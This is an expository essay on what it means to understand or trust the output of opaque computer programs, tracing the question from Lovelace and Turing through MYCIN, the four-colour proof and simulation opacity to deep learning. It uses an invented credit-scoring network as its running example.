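# What counts as understanding a machine's output after deep learning

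## What it means to understand a machine's output

A computer follows a procedure to turn an input into an output, which may be a label, a score, a sentence, an action or a proof. For most of the history of computing, people wrote these procedures, and understanding an output could mean tracing it back through the steps that produced it. Deep learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence, produces procedures that nobody wrote and that nobody can yet follow in full. Philosophers disagree about whether people who rely on such outputs have a new relation to their machines or face a familiar difficulty on a larger scale.

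A program is a set of instructions for a computer. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, contrast rule-based programs, whose creators fully determine their predictions, with machine learning, in which the creators specify only how the program learns to make predictions. This learning produces a trained model, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that an automatic method has adjusted on data.

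### The refused loan

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, introduce the problem with an invented applicant, Lucie, who applies online for a mortgage. She gives the bank her financial history and access to her social media accounts. Within minutes the bank turns her down because her credit score is 550, which counts as very poor. No employee takes part in the decision. The score comes from SmartCredit, a network with ten layers of 128 simple units each and about 150,000 weighted connections between them. Its programmers trained it on millions of old files until its scores came close to those that human assessors had given.

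Lucie wants to understand the 550, and she might want to know any of four things. One is what the output means. The bank can tell her that the number measures her creditworthiness on a scale from 1 to 1,000. She then understands it about as well as most people understand the figures that institutions send them, but she knows nothing about how the network produced it. Cappelen and Dever ask the harder question of why the number means that. Nothing in the arithmetic refers to credit, and the same network trained on other data could have ended up rating political affiliation. They look for the answer largely outside the network, in the causal history that connects its scores with earlier judgements about borrowers.

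Lucie may also ask how the machine produced the score. The bank lets her watch as about 100,000 integers go in, each layer transforms them, and a score of 550 comes out. She points to a unit in the middle whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her credit. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself. Lucie has seen all the arithmetic but still cannot tell whether her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or her habit of following fans of French film on Twitter counted against her. A stranger watching the same numbers would not even learn that they concerned a loan. Seeing the steps is therefore not enough for procedural transparency, the condition in which a person can find out and follow the procedure behind an output, because someone must also be able to describe the steps at a level that a person can follow.

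Knowing how the machine reached Lucie's score is different from having reason to believe that she is a poor risk. If the bank finds over ten years that borrowers with scores near 550 default about as often as the score predicts, it has grounds for believing the score, although nobody on its staff can follow the procedure. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) makes the general point that people may establish trust in a method without understanding how it works. If an auditor instead managed to trace most of Lucie's missing points to the French film fans, Lucie would know how the machine had reached 550, but the bank would have less reason to believe the score. Agreement with the old assessors would not help much either, because it would show that SmartCredit reproduces their judgement, including their prejudices, but not whether that judgement predicted repayment well.

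People can also learn something about the world from an output, such as why some borrowers fail to repay. A bank could have a well-tested score and still not learn this. Similarly, Beisbart and Räz give the example of an opaque model that may classify a tumour as cancerous without improving anyone's scientific understanding of tumours. They also report a contrary argument from the philosopher Emily Sullivan. She argues that learning is limited mainly by a lack of insight into how the model relates to its subject, and that people can have this insight even when the model is opaque. If she is right, a bank with independent evidence linking certain spending patterns to default could learn about borrowers from SmartCredit even though its weights remained unreadable. The bank would learn about borrowers in general, and might have no better support for any individual's score.

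Explaining why a decision was made is not fully separate from explaining how, since Beisbart and Räz point out that anyone who states the reasons for a decision must give at least a partial account of how it arose. Still, a model's makers typically ask how it turns inputs into outputs, while people subject to its decisions more often ask why. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) traces the whole demand for transparency to the human practice of justifying decisions. It adds that people ask one another for limited justification, never for full disclosure, which they could hardly give about themselves.

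Understanding can also be practical. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart distinguishes grasping a correct explanation from having skills that help a person achieve some aim. On that account, a loan officer who has worked to learn when SmartCredit's scores are wrong understands something that a person who reads its weights may not.

Reports of how well people understand their machines are hard to interpret unless they specify which kind of understanding they mean. In the survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46 per cent of the firms that used AI or planned to within three years said they only partly understood it, and 34 per cent said they understood it completely, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The Bank attributed the lack of understanding to greater use of models from outside suppliers, so some of it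 had a commercial cause rather than a mathematical one. Some of the firms that reported complete understanding may run models simple enough to follow. Others probably meant that they knew what their system was for and how well it performed.

### Reasons and reliability

Justification is what entitles a person to believe that something is true. Philosophers have long disagreed about what provides it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, internalists argue that a person cannot know something without sufficiently good reasons that she could find by reflection. Externalists deny this. The most prominent of them, the reliabilists, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot give any reasons for it.

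Internalism and externalism both face difficulties. Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, grants that externalism explains well why justified beliefs are likely to be true. It does worse with an imagined person whom a demon feeds false experiences indistinguishable from ordinary ones. Her way of forming beliefs is unreliable, yet she seems as justified as anyone else. Both camps have made large concessions, and Vahid takes pluralism about justification seriously.

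Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the dispute to algorithms by defining two views of when a person is justified in believing an output. Under the view he calls transparency, the person is justified if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path through the algorithm that led to the output, and the person has reasons to believe that this was the path. Under his own view, computational reliabilism, the person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm has a propensity to give true outputs most of the time, not merely a good record so far. Evidence of reliability comes from technical tests, the scientific practice around the algorithm, and the community that accepts or rejects its results.

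A high test score is not enough, as Durán illustrates with a notorious case. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. When they shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network, its performance fell to chance, which suggested that it had originally picked up some real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal from facial traits, however accurately the network sorts the photographs. He adds that inspecting the network would not provide that justification, because it is circular to justify an output by appealing to the same functions that produced it.

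The example supports his distinction between accuracy and reliability. It also shows how much his account relies on ordinary reasons. People reject the face classifier because of what they know about crime, faces and the collection of photographs, and they can state those reasons. Durán uses "internal" to mean inside the algorithm, whereas in the older debate it means accessible to the believer. A bank with ten years of repayment records has reasons that it can produce and examine, and none of them comes from inside SmartCredit. So an internalist need not insist on procedural transparency, but she must decide whether reasons from outside the procedure are good enough, and for whom. They may satisfy a bank that manages thousands of loans but not Lucie, who has applied for one.

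### Instruments and other people's word

People have always relied on things they could not check for themselves, and one of two familiar models for doing so is the scientific instrument. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of the Geiger counter, in which a passing ionised particle frees an electron, which frees more electrons until the charge is large enough to measure. Users can rely on the counter without knowing this. Seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified, but Galileo still kept improving his telescopes. The astronomers needed good reason to think that a steady physical process connected the instrument with the thing observed, and some knowledge of the conditions under which the instrument worked.

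The other model is testimony, the word of another person. A physicist who cannot follow a proof may accept the theorem because the mathematician who proved it is well regarded and other mathematicians have reviewed the work. Duede quotes John Hardwig's condition that the chain of appeals to authority "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". Testimony also has a moral side that instruments lack. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), in a summary of a paper by Billy Wheeler, observes that people do not, strictly speaking, blame an instrument for its errors. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, builds on a similar idea, that researchers can trust, in the full sense, only agents who can take responsibility for what they do.

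SmartCredit fits neither model comfortably. Nobody can reproach it, but people do not always treat such systems as they treat a thermometer, either. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) contrasts calculators and clocks, which people do not usually regard as authorities, with AI, to which they may defer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority. Roughly, an authority is someone whom a person rightly believes to be able and prepared to help her reach her goals as a knower, because the authority is in a much better position than she is. It sounds odd to call a network "prepared" to help, but the definition does not require that the authority be able to answer for a mistake.

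Duede concludes by elimination that reliance on deep learning belongs to a new category. Past success alone cannot justify belief in a model's reliability, he argues, because test data usually resemble the training data, and models that do equally well on the test may behave very differently in use. A trained model is a mathematical function of its input, so it differs from an instrument like a Geiger counter, where a physical process links the world to the output. It also differs from a computer simulation, whose users know which principles its steps carry out and when those principles apply. It cannot count as an expert either, because even if it had reasons for its outputs, nobody could evaluate them. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such models, though he believes philosophers have yet to describe this kind of justification properly.

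The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with early telescopes. If astronomers could establish by trial where an unexplained lens worked, a bank might do the same for SmartCredit. Duede answers that the physical behaviour of glass or mercury is stable, while nobody can say in advance where a trained model will fail. Yet the model's weights are also stable once training is over. The applicants change, and an instrument can also mislead when it is used in untested conditions. How much instruments and models differ in this respect depends on how well tests can establish the conditions in which each is reliable, which is an empirical question. Duede also assumed, writing in 2022, that there was no good reason to think networks contain general rules people could understand, and that is an empirical question too.

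### Three theses and two readings

The claim that deep learning has changed the relation between people and computers combines three theses:

- Authorship: people used to write the procedure, and now they train a model and observe what it does.
- Access: the procedure behind an output is therefore no longer available to them.
- Standards: what counts as understanding an output, trusting it or answering for it therefore changes.

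Each can be more or less true. On authorship, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes how trained systems take over modelling work that people used to do, such as choosing which features of the data matter. Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries*, answer that displacement comes in degrees and that people still create the models, test them and interpret the results. In Lucie's case, people chose the old files, the measure of error and the scale from 1 to 1,000, but not the weights.

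People do not lose access to a program's workings just because they did not write it, since programmers can read code that others wrote. Even a program that people did write may run through more steps than anyone could check. Paul Humphreys, who calls such a process epistemically opaque, raised this worry about computer simulations in the 2000s. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss replied that people can still interpret a simulation's equations and solution method even when nobody can check a particular run. Duede accepts this reply but argues that a trained model lacks the interpretable equations and method that a simulation has. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* similarly holds that no one can tell how a deep network represents the phenomenon it makes predictions about.

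A change in our ability to follow a machine's steps doesn't imply a change in the standards for believing its output if the old standards never required following them. A reliabilist can say that outputs always deserved belief because a reliable process produced them, and that following the steps was one of several ways to check that process.

The strong reading of the three theses is that people now have a new kind of relationship with computers. Duede holds a careful version of this view. Big Medium's *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We’ll Never Understand* relays a popular version from the writer David Weinberger, who calls the justification that computers provide "alien" but not therefore wrong. The weak reading is that deep learning has increased a difficulty people already had. An essay in Eurozine supports this reading by observing ironically that 2016 headlines about computer systems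 we no longer fully understand imply that we understood the earlier ones.

Evidence can help decide between the strong and weak readings. The strong reading would be better supported if engineers, given time, could explain any output of an older program in terms of its subject matter, but could not do so for a trained model however long they worked. It would also be better supported if testing could not fully justify trust in a model, whereas calibration can for instruments and scrutiny of their reasons can for experts. Records of people relying on written programs they could not follow support the weak reading, as does any success in recovering a procedure from a model's weights. It is also supported when institutions manage opaque outputs with methods they already use for people whose reasoning is opaque, such as performance records and rights of appeal. The answer may differ among the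 three theses. Someone may think that authorship has changed in kind but standards have hardly changed, because the assessors whose files trained SmartCredit could not have fully explained their own judgements.

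## Written programs and the limits of following them, 1843 to 2009

The strong reading assumes that people had procedural transparency and lost it with deep learning. The best evidence that they had it is also the oldest, Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. She wrote that the engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" but could not originate anything. Her example was a procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many parts of mathematics. Her table lists each operation, the columns of the engine that supply the numbers, and the column that receives the result. Anyone with the table and a pencil can do everything the engine would have done, and can also catch mistakes. Modern readers who worked through the steps found that the printed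 table swaps the two numbers in one division.

Lovelace's notes also show why people could not keep following programs in this way. The engine would need 330 rounds of multiplication and subtraction to eliminate nine unknowns from ten equations, and three punched cards, used repeatedly, could direct them all. She recommended the engine for results that people find difficult or impossible to work out without error, such as the motion of the moon. Astronomers had published competing values for about 295 coefficients of that motion, and only 101 agreed exactly. She also observed that a purely numerical result retains "no trace whatever of the processes" that led to it. From the start, then, people needed the written procedure to explain an output, and the machine was most useful where they could not reliably carry out that procedure themselves.

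Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took up Lovelace's remark and argued that people may know what they have told a machine to do without knowing what will result. He reported that machines often surprised him, largely because he had calculated too little or too carelessly before running them. He wrote that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. If that were true, a computer could never surprise its programmer.

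Turing had also set up a small program on the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given any sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. Turing could follow the program because he knew what he had put into the machine. Observers had seen only its outputs, and the program would no longer be opaque to them if they were given the code.

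Turing expected learning machines to be harder to understand than written programs. He estimated that sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation, so he proposed building a simpler "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computation, by contrast, the user aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, though Turing added that people achieve this only "with a struggle".

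Turing's distinction between writing a program and teaching a machine was thus almost the same as the one in the strong reading, but he did not think the difference was very deep. He suggested that intelligent behaviour departs only slightly from the disciplined behaviour of computation, and that most of the programs people could put into a machine would make it do things they could not make sense of.

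### Wiener and Samuel

In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features of the game that seemed likely to matter. He did not specify how much weight each feature should carry, or even whether it should count for or against a player.

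The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, took checkers programs of this kind as evidence that machines could escape the fully effective control of their makers. He granted that people may, in principle, eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But they might understand it only long after the machine had finished its task, too late for criticism to be of use. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that automatic programming takes away from designers and operators "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

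Samuel replied in *Science* in September of the same year. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, and apart from rare malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (abridged text in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He did not change his mind, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) he called Wiener's later concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and Wiener's fears largely unjustified.

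Samuel and Wiener were partly answering different questions. Samuel was explaining where a machine's purposes come from, and Wiener was asking what people would know in time to act on it. A programmer can supply every purpose and still learn too late what the program is doing. Samuel's checkers player is also hard to reconcile with his claim that whatever comes out of a machine was put in by someone, because he had not put in the weights that made it win.

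Samuel could still read those weights, because each was attached to a feature of the game that he had chosen. He could see from the list which features the program had learned to weight most heavily. SmartCredit's weights have no such labels. In Samuel's program, people had already given up part of the authorship but kept most of the access, so the first of the three theses can be true without the second.

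### Programs that outgrew their programmers

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, at first thought that an explanation would remove the mystery from any program. His own program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist with simple rules. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, it scanned the user's sentence for keywords such as "you" or "I" and applied a rule for that keyword. One rule replaced "I am" with "How long have you been" and repeated the words that followed, whatever they meant. When no rule worked, the program replied with a phrase such as "please go on". In *ELIZA* (1966), Weizenbaum wrote that a program explained plainly enough loses its magic and "stands revealed as a mere collection of procedures, each quite comprehensible".

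Weizenbaum's explanation of ELIZA had less effect on its users than he expected. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users still felt intimacy with the program after he had described how it worked and told them that it understood nothing. His secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reproduces a passage in which he later wrote that he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became involved with the program. These are anecdotes about a handful of people, but they count against the idea that people who know a procedure will automatically give its outputs the weight they deserve.

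Programs that many people had altered over the years were harder to explain than ELIZA, which was small. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* (1967), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, called it a "false belief" that computers can do only what people program them to do. A programmer has to be precise about grammar, he argued, but may have only a vague idea of the process that the program carries out. He showed how programmers lose their understanding of a program with the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river without the cannibals eating anyone. Suppose that someone has changed one part of a program for solving it, so that another part no longer checks certain positions, and a missionary dies. A programmer can study the whole program and repair the fault, or can more quickly add an instruction that forbids the position. After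 enough such patches, the programmer can no longer predict what will happen and "begins to hope instead of know".

Minsky presented this as part of what made programming a good way to explore half-formed ideas, but Weizenbaum saw it as a danger. In a chapter on incomprehensible programs in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described large systems that teams had built piece by piece, and whose original programmers had often left. Nobody could state the rules by which these systems reached their results, and people were afraid to change them much because a large change might stop them from working altogether. Yet the organisations that used these systems could no longer manage without them. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage that the blogger Natalie quotes, Weizenbaum rejected the belief that people can program only what they thoroughly understand, arguing that programming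 is usually experimental.

Rosenberg (1980) argued in the abstract of her MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, that the incomprehensibility of a system is strongly related to the need to trust it. The same connection appears in later debates about deep learning, but she was writing about large, complex systems in general.

In these cases, people could no longer explain the program as a whole. A programmer could still work out what a given line did, and a team with enough time and money could have reconstructed much more. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) recalls studying in the 1980s how programmers do this. He analysed what they said aloud while maintaining software, and built a system that rewrote programs in terms of familiar patterns, hoping the shorter versions would be easier to understand. His method assumed that understanding a program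 means recognising what its parts are for, and that this can be recovered from the code. The opacity that worried Weizenbaum came from size, haste and staff turnover, all of which people could in principle address.

### MYCIN and the reasons behind its rules

Another group of researchers tried to build programs that could explain their own outputs. The best known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. It contained several hundred if-then rules that the researchers had written with medical specialists. Each rule had a number indicating the strength of its conclusion. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could achieve the goal, then tried to determine whether their conditions were met, asking the physician questions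 when necessary.

The following three rules are invented, but they have the same form as MYCIN's:

- Rule A: if the organism is rod-shaped and does not hold a certain laboratory stain, and the patient's immune defences are weak, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Pseudomonas*.
- Rule B: if the patient's white-cell count is very low, the patient's immune defences are weak (strength 1).
- Rule C: if the patient has severe burns, there is evidence of strength 0.4 that the organism is *Pseudomonas*.

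Suppose the program has the laboratory results and is trying rule A. It must establish whether the patient's defences are weak, so it finds rule B and requests the white-cell count. The physician doesn't see why the count is relevant and types WHY. The program displays rule B and reports that it is checking the patient's defences. If the physician types WHY again, the program goes up one level and displays rule A, noting that the organism's shape and the stain result are already established.

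The physician then enters a very low count and confirms that the patient has severe burns. When the program concludes that the organism is probably *Pseudomonas*, the physician can type HOW, and the program lists rules A and C and the facts that satisfied them. Rule A gives a strength of 0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.4 before certainty. Rule C closes four-tenths of that gap, so the combined strength is 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76.

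WHY moves up the chain of rules towards the goal, and HOW moves down it towards the facts. In both cases the program displays the rules it used, so its explanations are faithful by design to what produced the output. MYCIN's users therefore had procedural transparency.

Physicians seemed to want explanations from consultation programs. In Randy Teach and Shortliffe's 1981 survey of attitudes to computer consultation, doctors rated the ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions above every other capability listed, and put never making a wrong diagnosis near the bottom. This suggests that they expected to catch errors themselves, as they would with a colleague, and needed the reasons to do so. But the survey recorded what doctors said they would demand of a system, which may differ from what they would use.

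In a 1979 evaluation by Victor Yu and colleagues, outside specialists judged 65 per cent of MYCIN's treatments for meningitis acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of the Stanford faculty. MYCIN performed well on this small test and gave explanations on request, but hospitals never took it into routine use.

William Clancey found a deeper limit when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The rules worked well for diagnosis but left out much of what a student needed to know. One rule, discussed in his 1983 paper, advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could display the rule but had no record of the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing teeth and discolours them. A student needs to know that reason to see that the rule should be broken if a child's life depends on tetracycline.

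Clancey also found that the order of a rule's conditions could hide strategy. One rule tested whether the patient was over seventeen before testing for alcoholism. The specialists had added the age test only to keep the program from needlessly asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but a printed trace did not distinguish it from the medical reasoning around it.

Clancey's work shows that a person can follow every step to an output and still lack good grounds for believing it. The trace shows how MYCIN reached its output, but whether to believe the rules depends on facts about teeth, drugs and bacteria that the program did not contain. Those facts could still be found, because someone had written the tetracycline rule for a reason and a student could ask a specialist what it was. In SmartCredit, the only reason for a particular weight's value was that the adjustment reduced the model's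 errors. The clearest advantage of writing a procedure ourselves is probably that someone can justify each step, more than that anyone can see it.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians met the problem in a purer form, because a proof is supposed to give the reasons for its conclusion as well as the steps. The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ in colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof by contradiction in 1976. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest one. Appel and Haken listed 1,834 configurations, or small arrangements of regions, and showed that any such smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then had to show that each configuration was reducible, meaning that a map containing it could not be the smallest counterexample, because any colouring problem it posed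 would already arise in a smaller map. If every configuration is reducible, there is no smallest counterexample, and therefore no counterexample.

A computer carried out the reducibility checks. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) describes the task more simply as confirming that 1,834 graphs can be coloured with four colours, and puts the running time at over a month. Nobody could go through the result step by step, so the proof was not surveyable, that is, not short and ordered enough for a person to check. Nobody has since found a proof that people can check without a computer.

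Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed the nature of mathematical knowledge. Mathematicians had thought they knew theorems a priori, by reasoning alone. But anyone who believes the four-colour theorem, he argued, also relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. That premise is about how a machine behaves, so only experience can support it. He concluded that running the program was a kind of experiment, and that the knowledge it gave was real but empirical.

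Tymoczko made the point with a story about a community of Martian mathematicians and a genius called Simon. At first Simon proves his theorems in the usual way. Later he just announces that he has verified a result whose proof is too long to write down, and his colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko held that an appeal to a computer has the same form, though people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

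Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveyability matters because it lets people check a proof, but is not part of what makes something a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken had found a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed with Tymoczko that the knowledge was empirical but argued, as Duede and Davey report, that mathematics had always been empirical in some sense.

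Tyler Burge made the most far-reaching objection in 1998, starting from the role of memory in proofs. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof may remember that she has already proved a certain lemma and carry on. She does not first test her memory, and her published proof contains no premise about her brain. Burge concluded that memory is a resource for reasoning, and that such resources "are, other things equal, to be believed". The mathematician may have to give up her belief if she discovers that she misremembered, but until then she needs no empirical evidence that her memory works. Someone who trusts a thermometer does need such evidence, because she is relying on more than reasoning.

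Burge classed Appel and Haken's computer with memory. The two mathematicians had designed the procedure, and the machine did what they would have done themselves, only faster and without tiring. Duede and Davey, who defend this view, add that Appel and Haken could in principle say at any moment which case the machine was checking and how far it had got. They call such a program mathematically transparent. In the philosopher Kathleen Creel's later terms, people understood the algorithm and the code, though nobody could follow the run.

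Tymoczko used Simon to show what computer proofs have in common with testimony. Burge imagined a similar genius, whose explanations nobody else can understand, to show how they differ. A long record of success may give other mathematicians inductive grounds for believing such a person, but not the a priori grounds that Appel and Haken had for believing their program.

Tymoczko and Burge disagree about the part that reliability plays in the justification. Both would agree that Appel and Haken should have withdrawn their claim if they had discovered a fault in the hardware. Tymoczko would say that their belief had always rested on the assumption that the hardware worked. On Burge's account, the discovery would cancel an entitlement for which they had never needed evidence. Duede and Davey concede that people had to test the computer and the program thoroughly, but they regard the tests as ensuring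 that the machine could do the reasoning, and the reasoning itself as the ground for the theorem.

This reply is weakest where computers differ from memory. People cannot reason at all without trusting their memory, so demanding that they test it first would be self-defeating. But they can reason without a computer, as they did for most of history, so it seems fair to expect evidence that the machine works before they rely on it, as Appel and Haken did in practice. However, mathematicians also check one another's long proofs for slips, and few would say that this turns a proof into an experiment.

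Later events offer some support to each side. In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt found a significant error in the part of the argument that people had checked by hand, which Appel and Haken had to correct. This suggests that the computer was at least as reliable as the people checking by hand. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues produced a new computer proof with 633 configurations, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier verified the theorem in Coq, a proof assistant. Tymoczko could have compared these efforts to scientists repeating an experiment with better instruments, while Burge could answer that the mathematicians were only re-examining an argument.

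Tymoczko thought the four-color theorem was believable even though no one had followed the steps of the proof, because computers are reliable. Burge didn't require anyone to follow the steps either, but he required people to understand the procedure that generated them. Appel and Haken's program meets this standard and a trained model does not, although Duede and Davey argue that a transparent proof-checker can make up for this. Burge's position supports a version of the strong reading, in which the important change is the loss of a procedure people can understand, long after they had stopped following individual runs.

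### Simulation and epistemic opacity

Scientists had stopped following individual runs of their simulations simply because the runs had too many steps to check. A simulation computes how a system such as the atmosphere or a star changes over time, usually from equations that nobody can solve exactly on paper. The program divides time and space into small pieces and approximates the result for each. A person who checked one operation per second without sleeping would need about 32 years to check a billion, and large simulations use many more than that.

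Humphreys named this condition epistemic opacity in 2004. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* quotes his explanation that, in many simulations, people cannot directly inspect or verify most of the steps between the initial and final states. Under the more general definition in his 2009 paper, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those relevant to judging it. The same process can therefore be opaque to a doctor but clear to its programmer, and it can become clear to the doctor later.

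He also defined a stricter condition. A process is essentially opaque to a person, X, if it is impossible, "given the nature of X", for that person to know all the relevant elements. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* takes this wording from a 2011 paper. Turing's program at Manchester was opaque in practice to anyone who had only its replies, but reading the code would have made it clear. The systems that Weizenbaum described were also opaque in practice, though understanding them would have taken far more work. Large simulations are more plausibly opaque in essence, because checking one would take longer than a human lifetime.

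Whether a program is essentially opaque under Humphreys' definition depends mostly on what belongs to a person's nature and which elements of the process are "relevant". If a short life and slow calculation belong to human nature, the run behind the four-colour theorem is essentially opaque, even though each step in it is easy. If they are only practical limits, hardly any written program is essentially opaque. The definition also does not settle which elements a person has to know in order to judge a process. An engineer may think that every step matters, while a reliabilist may count only how often the process gives true results. Burge would count the algorithm as relevant and most of the individual steps as dispensable. People who agree on all the facts about a program can therefore disagree about whether it is opaque.

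In 2011 Humphreys concluded from opacity that computational science uses methods that "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Instruments had already done this for perception, since astronomers long ago stopped relying on the naked eye. But scientists still shaped their theories and methods to suit what people could represent and calculate, until computers removed that restriction. Humphreys thought science was in a hybrid state for the time being, in which people and machines share the work and people have to translate what the machines do into terms they can use. He could also imagine a fully automated science that would not need this translation.

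Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had attacked claims of this kind in a 2009 paper, and Humphreys wrote his own paper of that year partly in response. Frigg and Reiss thought that philosophers had greatly overstated the novelty of simulation, and that the problems it raises are mostly old ones about models, approximations and experiments, which philosophers had already discussed in other settings. They did not deny that simulations were useful to science or that people could not check them by hand, only that these facts called for a new philosophy of science, since scientists had always relied on idealised models and on calculations that most of them had not checked.

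Humphreys answered that philosophers should consider what people can do in practice, not only what they could do in principle. An ideal reasoner could check every step of a simulation, but actual scientists have to decide what to believe with limited abilities. This is a good reason to study opacity, but it does less to show that opacity is new, since the astronomers whose lunar tables Lovelace complained about also depended on long calculations by other people.

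Frigg and Reiss's point that a simulation's equations remain interpretable is more convincing, but climate models show its limits. Eric Winsberg argued in 2018, in a passage also quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, that climate modellers do not always fully understand which features of a model account for its successes and failures. They wrote the code and know the equations, but the parts interact in ways they cannot disentangle. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* makes a similar claim about simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. It attributes some of the difficulty with proposed machine-learning methods in that field to these written simulations rather than to the opacity of the trained models.

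Readable equations therefore do not guarantee that anyone knows why a program succeeds or fails, but they do give people somewhere to start. A climate modeller who suspects that a model's clouds are wrong can find the code that computes cloud cover, read its assumptions about water vapour, change it and rerun the model. Nobody at the bank could do the same with a unit in the middle of SmartCredit.

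## What changes when a program is trained instead of written

No programmer decided what a unit in the middle of SmartCredit should do. The difference between writing a program and training one is easiest to see in a task people have done both ways, such as reading handwritten digits. In a 2021 essay for Aeon, David Weinberger describes how a programmer would traditionally tell the computer that a 1 is an upright straight line and that an 8 is a small circle on top of a larger one. Such a program misreads many digits, because people don't write them so neatly. To train a model instead, developers collect thousands of images of digits, label each with the right number, and let an automatic method find statistical relationships between the pixels and the labels, without telling it anything about lines or circles.

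### How training sets the weights

Suppose the old assessors at Lucie's bank deducted points for late payments, and the bank wants a model to predict the deduction. The model multiplies the number of late payments, x, by a weight, w. One old file shows two late payments and a deduction of six points. Training starts from an arbitrary weight, say 1, so the model at first predicts a deduction of two points.

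The developers choose a loss, which is a formula for how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is the square of the error, here (2 − 6)² = 16. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss, written ∇L, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. If y is the true deduction, the gradient is 2 × (wx − y) × x, or 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. It is negative, so a larger weight would reduce the loss. The program then updates the weight by the rule

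w ← w − η∇L

where η is the learning rate, a small number that the developers set. If η is 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8. The model now predicts 3.6, and the loss has fallen to 5.76. Another step raises the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer and closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Nobody told the model that a late payment costs three points.

Training a large network applies the same rule to all its weights at once. SmartCredit's gradient is a list of about 150,000 numbers, one for each weight, and a method called backpropagation computes them by working backwards from the output through the layers. The program usually averages the loss over a small batch of files, updates every weight, and moves on to the next batch, often going through the whole collection many times. Stein and Raidl (2026) explain in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine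 Learning* that developers then test the model on data kept out of training. If it does badly, they change settings such as the learning rate or the design of the network, and train it again.

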